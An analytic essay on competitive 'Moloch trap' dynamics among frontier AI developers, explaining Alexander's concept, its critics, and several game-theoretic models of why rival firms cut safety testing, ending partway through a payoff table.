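# The Moloch trap in AI development: how competition leads developers to cut safety

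## The Moloch trap and what it means for AI developers

In a Moloch trap, competitors each give up something they all value because whoever keeps it falls behind. Once all of them have given it up, none has gained an advantage over the others, and all are worse off than when they started. It is also called a multipolar trap because it requires several parties with nobody in charge of them.

Applied to AI developers, the argument is roughly that most would like to test their models thoroughly before release, but each expects a rival that tests less to release first and take its customers. So they all test less than any of them wanted to, and some of the resulting harm falls on people who had no say.

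The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available. As of October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, followed by Meta and xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete largely through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

What they might give up is safety, and they can give it up piecemeal. A safety shortcut is any cut in testing, safeguards, security, documentation or safety research that a developer makes to move faster or spend less:

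- in testing, giving evaluators days with a new model where they need weeks, or dropping a test for dangerous abilities;
- in safeguards, releasing a model with weak filters against requests for help with, say, a cyberattack;
- in security, guarding the model's parameters poorly against theft, or running risky tests on computers that the developer has not properly sealed off;
- in documentation, publishing a late or thin system card (the report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards), or none;
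- in safety research, moving staff or computing power from it to products.

The definition of a shortcut includes the developer's motive. A developer that drops a test because it measured nothing useful has not taken a shortcut, though outsiders may not be able to tell the difference.

### Where the name comes from

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom worshippers sacrifice children. The American poet Allen Ginsberg used the name in "Howl", which he wrote in 1954 and 1955, for a civilisation of factories, prisons, armies and money. *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, counts 39 uses of the name in the second part of the poem.

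In *Meditations on Moloch*, a July essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander (2014) turned the poem's god into a term for a kind of competition. He asks why arrangements last when everyone living under them hates them. Part of his answer is that nobody has to want them. Each person responds sensibly to their own incentives, and together these responses produce the bad result. He thinks it is useful to name the system after a god because doing so makes clear how little the system resembles someone with intentions.

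One of Alexander's fourteen examples shows the mechanism in isolation. Some rats reach an island full of food, where they have time to make art. They breed until there is barely enough food, and from then on the competition rewards only survival, the X in his general account. A sect of rats gives up art to spend more time foraging. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, so the sect grows, and the artists must do the same or dwindle. Eventually every rat forages full time, so none has gained an advantage over its neighbours, and there is no more art. The rats then give up the next value they can trade for a little more food, and in Alexander's account this continues until they have nothing left to trade.

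In a race to the bottom, competitors lower a standard step by step as each matches the others' cuts. The phrase usually refers to governments that undercut one another's taxes and regulations to attract business. Alexander includes that example, and he thinks the phrase applies equally well to the rats.

He also asks why competition has not already driven the world all the way to the bottom, and names four things that hold the process back. Resources may be plentiful enough that nobody has to compete to the limit. Some cruelties and cost-cutting measures reach physical limits and no longer give an advantage. Competition often rewards what people want anyway, since a company has to please its customers. And people can coordinate through laws, customs or contracts that punish whoever breaks them. The third restraint can fail when customers don't know about a harm or don't suffer it themselves.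 Suppose, he writes, that coffee growers find a pesticide that raises yields but makes the drinkers ill without their knowing why, so they can't punish the growers for it. Or suppose that the plantation destroys the habitat of a rare bird. The drinkers are unharmed, so the market gives the grower no reason to stop.

The bird's case involves an externality, a cost of someone's action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Alexander gives another example with figures, which Nintil, a blog that published a long reply to him, sets out in full. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others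 drop to $699. He saves $300 a month and bears only $1 of the $1,000 in damage his waste does, so he switches the filter off, and his neighbours soon do the same.

### Two developers and one safety check

In Alexander's essay, AI is a future superintelligence that might end all such competition, for good or ill. To apply his mechanism to companies, suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth 100, and each decides whether to run a safety check before release. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one skips the check, it releases earlier and takes 70, leaving 30 for the other. Each skipped check also causes expected harm of 40 (the size of the possible damage multiplied by its probability). Each developer bears 10 of that harm, for example through lost trust or an industry-wide scandal, and outsiders bear the other 20.

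| Choices | Developer A | Developer B | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A skips, B checks | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| A checks, B skips | 20 | 60 | −20 |
| Both skip | 30 | 30 | −40 |

If only one developer skips its check, it gets 70 of the market and loses 10 to the resulting harm, which leaves it with 60. Its rival gets 30 and also loses 10, which leaves it with 20. If both skip, they split the market evenly again, but each loses 10 from its own skipped check and 10 from the other's, so each ends with 30.

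If B checks, A gets 50 by checking and 60 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 20 by checking and 30 by skipping. Skipping is better by 10 either way, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore skip and get 30 each, though they would have gotten 50 each if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Both skipping is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no party gains by changing only its own, so a developer that went back to checking alone would drop from 30 to 20.

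When only one developer skips the check, it gains 10 overall because it takes 20 of market from its rival and suffers 10 in harm. The rival loses that 20 and a further 10 from the harm, and outsiders lose 20. The shift in market share creates no value, so the combined loss is 40, all of it harm from skipping the check. When both developers skip it, the total for developers and outsiders falls from 100 to 20.

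These figures are invented, and fairly small changes to them produce a different game. If a developer that skipped checks had to compensate outsiders for their loss of 20, skipping alone would earn it 40, less than the 50 it would get by checking. If its rival were already skipping, it would get 10 by skipping too and 20 by checking. Both developers would therefore check, and the trap would disappear.

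If all 40 of the harm instead falls on outsiders, a developer that skips safety checks while the other runs them gets 70, and when both skip they get 50 each, as much as when both check. The developers lose nothing by cutting safety together, so strictly speaking they are no longer in a Moloch trap. Only outsiders are worse off, and the two companies would have no financial reason to sign an agreement to run the checks.

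A third change to the original figures makes trust the obstacle. If a developer caught skipping while its rival checks loses a further 15 in reputation, it gets 45, so it prefers to check as long as its rival does. If both skip, neither stands out and each still gets 30, while a developer that checks alone gets 20. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. It has two equilibria, one where both check and one where both skip, and the developers' expectations of each other determine which they reach. A credible assurance could be enough to get both to check, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a developer that believed its rival's promise would still gain by skipping. Researchers who have built formal models of the AI race disagree about which game it resembles.

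### How much competition the trap needs

Alexander's critics start by pointing out that his account predicts a bleaker world than the one most people live in. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) finds nearly all of Alexander's fourteen examples milder in practice than in theory. Poison does not regularly turn up in coffee, most countries hold their military budgets to a reasonable share of the economy, and plenty of employers pay more than the minimum wage. People who despair over Moloch, he argues, assume that a competitor must make any sacrifice that would give it an edge. That is true only where competition is close to perfect. A perfectly competitive market has many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and full knowledge, so the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit and a firm has no margin left to spend on anything else. His next post, *Perfect Competition*,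 argues that perfect competition destroys every value except the one it rewards, so the survival of other values shows that competition is imperfect.

That seems right, but it is an argument about the world as a whole. It rules out the claim that competition strips away everything, but doesn't settle whether a given industry will lose a particular standard. The example above has only two sellers, about as far from perfect competition as a contested market can be, and competition still removes the check. Mowshowitz also limits his optimism to problems that do not involve artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most intellectual work) or a similarly powerful optimiser.

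He also claims that giving up what one values is almost never more efficient, and that people do it so that others will notice. He says he has not yet justified this claim. If it were true of AI companies, a developer that cut its testing might save little time and mainly show investors how badly it wanted to win.

Nintil raises a different objection, that real competitors meet repeatedly, and in repeated games cooperation can be the better strategy. In the two-developer market, a developer that skips testing gains 10 once, but if its rival responds by skipping from then on, it loses 20 in every later round. The fish farmers could sign a contract that binds only if all of them sign, and let a court fine anyone who switches off a filter. Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the defection. It is fairly easy to inspect a filter, but much harder for outsiders to tell whether a company tested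 a model properly. A developer that expects one release to decide the market also may not care about later rounds. Nintil treats races to the bottom between governments as an empirical question, citing studies that found none in air pollution or environmental certification and one that found some evidence of a race in labour rules.

Alexander imagines sweatshop owners who would like to treat workers better but cannot afford to. Nintil replies that the owners may simply not care very much, which is the reply's most awkward point for anyone who blames competition. If the owners don't care, they aren't trapped, and the bad conditions reflect what they want. The same could be true of an AI company that talks about safety but cuts it.

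Mowshowitz uses the term "slack" for the middle ground between total competition and none, where one can do things that do not help one win and still survive. *Studies On Slack* (2020), a later essay by Alexander on Slate Star Codex, adopts the term and treats slack as the opposite of Moloch. In one of his examples, a newcomer that wants to challenge an established aircraft maker must lose money for years while it builds its factory. Those losses would ruin an ordinary firm but hardly matter to an owner with unlimited funds.

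Frontier AI looks more like the second case. There are few sellers, entry costs a great deal, and investors have put very large sums into the leading firms. Suppose that a developer in the example needs 25 to stay in business. If it runs the check and its rival doesn't, it gets 20 and fails, so it has little choice but to skip the check too. Investors could cover the gap and let it keep checking for years, but it would still get 10 more by skipping. Funding also creates slack only when investors are willing to wait. Investors who paid for a market leader may be the source of the pressure. Slate Star Codex adds that a competitor usually can't create slack for itself by competing less, because the others overtake it. Slack tends to come from a body that sets rules for the competitors, as when a university gives its researchers tenure.

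Having few firms helps because five companies can watch one another more easily than a thousand fish farmers can. But it also lets each company take a large share of the market from the others by moving first. We can't tell from theory which effect matters more, and the two-developer example rests on assumptions that still need to be tested.

The trap depends on safety work slowing developers down and on developers cutting it because their rivals do. In the example, skipping the check brings a market gain of 20, but there is no gain if the check takes little time or if customers will pay for it. A company that never valued the check would skip it even as a monopolist, so restraining its competitors would not change its behavior. The more of the harm falls on outsiders, the less developers gain from any agreement to stop skipping checks.

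## Formal models in which safety-minded developers still cut safety

In the example of two developers and one safety check, the trap follows directly from the invented payoffs. A theorist building a formal model starts instead with assumptions about how the race works, what winning is worth and how much danger a shortcut adds, then calculates what developers would do if each pursued its own interest, including its interest in avoiding a disaster. If the developers in the model still cut safety, the trap doesn't require anyone to be indifferent to the danger. A model alone can't establish much more than that, because we need other evidence to tell whether real developers are in such a race.

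### A leader with a rival close behind

The oldest of the four models discussed here comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, and the risk of disaster then depends only on that team's safety level. If it chose 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

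A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − d, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). So it will undercut the leader whenever s − d > s(1 − e), or s > d/e. To stay in front, the leader chooses a safety level of d/e, or full safety if d is at least e.

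With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. If it chose 0.6, the trailing team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of about 0.4. Letting the leader win would give the trailing team only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. When the leader chooses 0.4, the trailing team expects 0.2 either way, so it gains nothing by undercutting.

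If both teams had kept full safety, the leader would still have won. At an enmity of 0.5, its payoff would have been 1 and the trailing team's 0.5. Instead, their expected payoffs are 0.4 and 0.2. This is a Moloch trap in the strict sense, since both teams end up worse off and finish in the same order. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in practice the teams would reach this point gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other.

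They then let chance decide how capable the teams are. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill counts and the less a team gains by skimping on safety. The teams may know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. With a maximum of 2, the formulas in the report give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
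|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, greater enmity between teams and a larger number of teams both make disaster more likely, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, the winner is also more likely to take risks when all the teams' capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team turned out to be weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak. Researchers who built later models dispute this result.

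The model itself has exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger because a weak team is less likely to win. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%.

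Armstrong and colleagues use these results to suggest that funders could favour technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. Having fewer, larger teams would also be safer in most cases.

The model's weakest assumption is that the race ends only once, with a single AI that decides everything. This rules out the repeated dealings that sustain cooperation in Nintil's argument. The model may fit a final step to a decisive AI, if such a step exists, but it fits ordinary product launches poorly.

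### Racers who copy whoever is doing well

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds. It also uses evolutionary game theory, in which participants imitate whoever is earning more instead of calculating an equilibrium. A participant that follows safety procedures needs a certain number of development steps to reach supremacy in some field of AI. One that ignores them avoids their cost and moves faster by a factor of s. The leader earns a small benefit at each step, and the first to finish wins a far larger prize. Participants that tie split the winnings.

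The model simulates a population of 100 participants who race in pairs. A participant that ignores safety runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Others may also discover the shortcut at any step, in which case the participant earns nothing for that step. Some participants are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy whatever their opponent did last.

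When supremacy is close, the final prize far outweighs the other payoffs, so the main results can be worked out by hand. Payoffs here are the prize per step, scaled so that two safe participants who share it get 1 each. Two unsafe participants with a speed advantage of 1.5 finish sooner and so get 1.5 each per step, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. An unsafe participant racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 3 per step before accounting for the risk of losing it, and the safe one gets nothing.

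| Risk of a setback | Both safe, each gets | Both unsafe, each gets | Unsafe against safe gets | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Safe |

The participants do better if all of them are safe when 1 exceeds 1.5(1 − p), which means the risk p is above 0.33. But safe behaviour spreads only if it earns more on average than unsafe behaviour against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. Safe behaviour earns 1 against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, while unsafe behaviour earns 3(1 − p) and 1.5(1 − p), so safe behaviour earns more only when the risk is above 0.78. For any speed advantage s, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain from safety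 but imitation still drives the population to abandon it.

The dilemma zone contains both games described earlier. At a risk of 0.6, being unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.7, a participant that knew its opponent would be safe would also prefer to be safe, because its payoff would be 1 rather than 0.9. The race is then a stag hunt, and unsafe behaviour spreads only because being safe against an unsafe opponent gives such a low payoff. People who disagree about which game the AI race resembles may therefore partly be disagreeing about how dangerous the shortcuts are.

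In this model, enforcing safety does harm when the risk is below 0.33. At a risk of 0.2, for example, forcing both participants to be safe would cut each one's payoff from 1.2 to 1. Above 0.78, they behave safely without a rule. The paper concludes that regulation helps only between those two levels, and that a regulator has to know roughly how risky and how fast the unsafe route is. If supremacy is a long way off, the benefits at each step matter more than the final prize, and safe participants tend to prevail even at a risk of 0.6. When the risk is low, though, they can be so cautious that they do worse, and the paper favors encouraging risk-taking in that case. It reports much the same pattern with more than two participants and when participants share the damage from a setback. Experimenters have since run versions of the race with human players.

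The claim that safety rules can do harm depends on the weakest part of the model, its measure of welfare, which averages the payoffs of the participants in the race and leaves out everyone else. At a risk of 0.2, each participant gains 0.2 when both are unsafe. If each setback also caused outsiders a loss of more than 1 in the same units, their expected loss would exceed that gain, and enforcing safety would be the better policy. The model also assumes that a participant loses no more than its winnings in a setback. A 10% chance of death therefore counts the same as a 10% chance of losing a prize, even though death is a greater loss.

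### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Money plays little part in either of the previous models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom (the paper's term) and delays AGI.

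A firm with no competitors can't lose the race, so speed only gets it the prize sooner. Each additional rival makes it more likely that someone else will win, so the firm and its rivals all move more of their budgets to speed to keep their chances. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms raises both the industry's overall speed and the risk that AGI, when it comes, ends in catastrophe.

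With enough firms in the race, the danger grows so large that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms keep racing. In an account of the paper published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

In a made-up example, suppose that AGI without a catastrophe is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rival, that a catastrophe means a loss of 50 for each firm, and that AGI leads to catastrophe with probability 0.8. The firm that builds AGI then expects 20 − 40 = −20. If the rival is going to build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects −40. A firm that races with an even chance of winning expects −30, the average of −20 and −40. So it races, and its rival races for the same reason, though both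 would have gotten 0 if neither had raced.

That critical number of firms also determines how extra resources for each firm affect safety. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few enough firms that AGI is still worth having, they also make it safer, because firms put some of the extra money into safety. Beyond the critical number, they make it more dangerous. A government that restricted computing power in a market of two or three firms could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. Dziuda, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy, favours combining policies so that fewer firms compete and those that remain have the means to pursue safety as well as capability.

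Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that two further policies can help in some circumstances. If a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A public project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private firms. Both results depend on rivals believing the commitment, so a promise that a firm can quietly drop does little.

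It is less clear how far to trust the result about the number of firms, because one co-author had earlier come close to the opposite conclusion. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest that follows, but if the loosest player crosses an unknown danger threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A player that is stricter than everyone else gives up strength without making the world safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level. The player that values winning most determines how loose that level can get. If a small advantage in strength is decisive enough, the players drop nearly all restrictions, even when the prize is tiny compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

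In that model, two competitors are more dangerous than one, and also more dangerous than three or five if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. With more competitors, slightly loosening safety is less likely to change who wins, while a catastrophe still harms the developer almost as much. Polborn and his later co-authors thus agree that a lone developer would be safest, but they disagree about whether merging five developers into two would help, which is the question a competition authority would face.

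The models disagree because they describe the industry differently. The 2026 paper's weakest assumption is that total resources stay fixed when it compares few firms with many. A real entrant usually brings new money, and established firms may raise more in response. The paper's separate result on resources suggests that the added money would speed up the race, and that its effect on safety would depend on how crowded the market already was.

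### A catastrophe that drops out of the decision

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025; current draft May 2026) argues that no disaster, however large, would deter players from deploying an unsafe system if it would hit them all equally. In the model, two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The leader pays a cost to deploy. With some probability the system is safe, and the leader collects its value minus the follower's share. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and both players suffer the full harm.

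Suppose AGI is worth 100, deploying it costs 10, it is safe with probability 0.5, and the follower gets nothing. In a catastrophe, each player loses either 100 or 200.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Gain from deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | −50 | 40 |
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |

A player that deploys first expects 50 from the prize, minus 10 for deploying and minus half the harm from a catastrophe. A player that waits expects the same loss from a catastrophe, so that loss cancels out when a player compares the two options. Doubling the harm makes both players much worse off but leaves the advantage of deploying first at 40.

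Tan expresses the result as thresholds for the value of AGI. In the example, a player prefers to deploy before its rival once AGI is worth more than 20, however large the losses from a catastrophe. But deployment has a positive expected value only above 120 if each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and only above 220 if each would lose 200. Tan calls the range between 20 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", because a player in it deploys despite expecting to lose by doing so. The range widens as the catastrophe gets worse. A planner who counted both players' losses would deploy only above 220 in the first case and 420 in the second.

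He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, under which a country that refrains from a first strike survives. The country bears the cost of nuclear war only if it attacks, so a higher cost makes it more reluctant to attack. Waiting does not protect a competitor in the AGI race in this way.

The model's weakest point is that a player compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy, and never with neither deploying. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, the player in the example would compare −10 with 0 and wait, and a worse catastrophe would make it more willing to wait. Tan responds that his model begins once the race is under way, when each side assumes the other will accelerate. He contrasts it with a model from RAND, an American research organisation, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can last. His cancellation result therefore applies to developers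 who have already given up on stopping one another.

Tan also treats time oddly. He assumes that longer safety research makes a system safer, and he borrows a formula from finance for how the value of AGI might fluctuate. But his thresholds come from a comparison at a single moment, as he acknowledges, and the formula plays no part in them. Players never weigh another six months of research against the danger of losing the race, and they learn nothing by watching their rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that when firms can learn from their rivals' experiments, some delay to let others take the risk. In their model, competition can produce too little entry as well as premature deployment.

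Since the shared loss cancels out, Tan looks for losses that would fall on the leader alone. He proposes that a developer put up money before deployment, for example in escrow, and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. For the developer's decision to match the planner's, the amount must be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, which makes it 200 in the first case above. Tan admits that no company could post collateral for global ruin, so he recommends the scheme mainly for disasters that people would survive. The paper's text and equations also differ on when the developer forfeits the money. In the text, it does so for any uncertified deployment, but in the equations, it does so only if the system turns out to be unsafe. Under the rule in the text, 100 would be enough in the example.

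Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to deploy first. If the follower were guaranteed about 45% of the value, a developer in the example would wait for the same threshold as the planner. With an even split, it would have no reason to deploy first. Tan suggests a treaty or a "windfall clause" that redistributes the profits from AGI. He is less hopeful about measures that leave the payoffs unchanged, including voluntary agreements to pause. Inspections would let the leader take its time if they showed that its rival was years behind, but could set off a sprint if they showed that the rival was close. He also expects little from a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarms everyone, because it would raise the players' estimates of a cost that cancels out.

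### Racing while warning of disaster

Some people who build advanced AI say it could kill everyone. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes a post by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. In reply, Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said he believed the company was trying its best. That same week, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Many outsiders see no sense in issuing such warnings while continuing to build, and conclude that the warnings are insincere.

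The warnings could be sincere under these models. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm keeps racing for a prize with a negative expected value because most of the danger would remain if it withdrew. Such a firm would welcome a rule that slowed everyone. In the account by the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep pace, and not necessarily out of public spirit.

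Tan adds a motive that makes the race worse. Suppose a developer thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the developer expects 10 from deploying first and −50 from letting the rival do so, a difference of 60. If the loss is 200, it expects −30 and −100, a difference of 70. The loss from catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a larger loss now pushes the developer to go faster. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Rivals can all believe they are the safest, though at most one of them is right. On this account, a warning shot would speed up the race, because the developers most alarmed by it would be the most anxious to take the next step before their rivals.

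These explanations imply different attitudes to regulation. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a developer that rates its own system no safer than its rival's expects a payoff of −10 from deploying first and would gladly accept a ban that bound both, while the more confident developer expects 10 and would refuse. Both might call for regulation in general terms, so a developer's position on rules that would hold back its own releases is more informative.

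The models show that developers can fear disaster and still race. Because the models assume this fear, they don't show whether the warnings are sincere. A company that didn't care about the danger would race too, and it might ask for rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

### What safety costs and what being first is worth

In all four models, safety slows a developer down or weakens its position. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, and in the 2019 model, unsafe participants move faster by a fixed factor. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, safety and speed draw on the same budget, and in Tan's, safety improves only with time. Nobody derived these relationships from the records of AI companies. Han and colleagues say they turned to theory because there was too little data about the race. The models apply only to safety work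 that puts a developer at a net disadvantage.

The size of the speed advantage may matter less than one would expect. In the 2019 model, cutting it from 50% to 5% moves the dilemma zone from risks of 0.33 to 0.78 down to risks of about 0.05 to 0.68, which makes the zone wider. The faster participant wins the entire prize however narrow its lead, so a tiny advantage is worth almost as much as a large one. Making safety tests quicker would therefore do little to relieve the pressure to cut safety unless it removed the delay entirely.

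The value of being first matters much more. Tan's players have no reason to preempt if the winner and the runner-up share the prize equally, and in the 2013 model a leader keeps full safety if the teams care little which of them wins. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed near the front together through many releases, which suggests that the prize for any one release is well short of the whole market. The theorists mostly have in mind a final race to AGI in which the winner would take nearly everything. Developers may already be acting as if they were in that race, but its prize can't be measured because no such race has happened before.

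## Formal models in which rival developers hold back

Tan's result that the prospect of a worse catastrophe deters nobody applies only to developers who have given up on stopping one another. Some researchers argue that developers needn't give up, because the AI race is a stag hunt, or would be if they took the danger seriously. In a stag hunt, each developer holds back if it trusts its rival to do the same.

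### How dangerous AI must be for a joint pause to hold

Suppose two developers each decide whether to build a very powerful AI. If it works, whoever built it first gains W and the other loses W. With probability q it causes a catastrophe instead, and each developer loses D. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. If neither builds, both get 0.

A developer whose rival holds back expects (1 − q)W − qD from building. It does better to hold back too if that is less than 0, which happens when q is greater than W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. With W at 100 and D at 900, a developer's payoffs are:

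| Chance of catastrophe | Neither builds | It builds alone | Only its rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50 | −140 | −45 |
| 20% | 0 | −100 | −260 | −180 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a developer loses 100 by building alone but gains 80 by building if its rival does too. That makes the game a stag hunt, in which a joint pause and a joint race are both stable.

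Stability is a fairly weak property, though. At 20%, a developer does better to hold back only if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. At 12%, still above the threshold, it has to be 81% sure, and just above 10% it has to be almost certain. So a developer could agree that the danger justifies a pause and still sensibly decide not to pause first.

The argument also assumes that nobody else builds if these two stop. If a third developer will build regardless, the danger comes anyway and the other two are better off racing. Even without such a developer, it is harder to be confident that everyone will hold back in a larger group. If a developer has four rivals, each independently 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is only 41%. The most familiar form of this problem is whether Chinese developers would stop.

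The example also assumes that developers lose nothing by pausing. If each lost more than 100, perhaps because investors left, the developer facing a 20% risk would build even if its rival held back. The threshold also depends on whose loss D measures. An executive who expects to die in the catastrophe may well consider it many times worse than winning is good. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so if winning would double its value, D is no larger than W and the threshold is 50%. The argument for a stag hunt is therefore stronger for people who fear for their lives than for a company that considers only its shareholders' money.

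In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about two states racing towards superintelligence. They credit earlier papers with describing the race as a problem of trust. In their model, a state that pauses still builds the system, but more slowly and with full safety, while a state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They measure the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win.

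For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays a small part, their formulas give two thresholds. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does whatever it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. That last result contradicts Tan's because one state's restraint slightly lowers the risk of catastrophe here, while in Tan's basic model the danger is the same whoever deploys first. A state that pauses against a racing rival still wins about 18% of the time, and no catastrophe follows when it does, so the overall risk falls from 15% to about 12%.

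Greater uncertainty about who will win lowers both thresholds, because a shortcut is then less likely to decide the race. In an uneven race, the two sides can also make different choices. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, while the rival races because it has little to lose.

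Roussel and colleagues think a joint pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes set up since 2023. These are signs of concern, but we can't infer from them how much any government wants to avoid a catastrophe or whether it would give up a lead. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

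### Keeping pace with safety research

Developers could slow down just enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping for good. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for this in September 2026, under the name "pacing". In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down in this way without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1, which it can change at any time. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or of institutions' readiness, improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Once it exceeds that level, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk can grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. Until a disaster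 happens, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β.

The firms' choices depend on the hazard, which is the risk of disaster per unit of time. If both race, they advance faster than under pacing by 1 − g. Each unit of joint progress is worth α − β to each firm, so the extra growth is worth (1 − g)(α − β) to each. When the hazard is below this value, both firms prefer racing and permanent pacing can't last. When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria.

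In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, safety improves at half the maximum speed, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the payoffs, in multiples of a firm's current rate of profit, are:

| Hazard | Each gets if both race | Each gets if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
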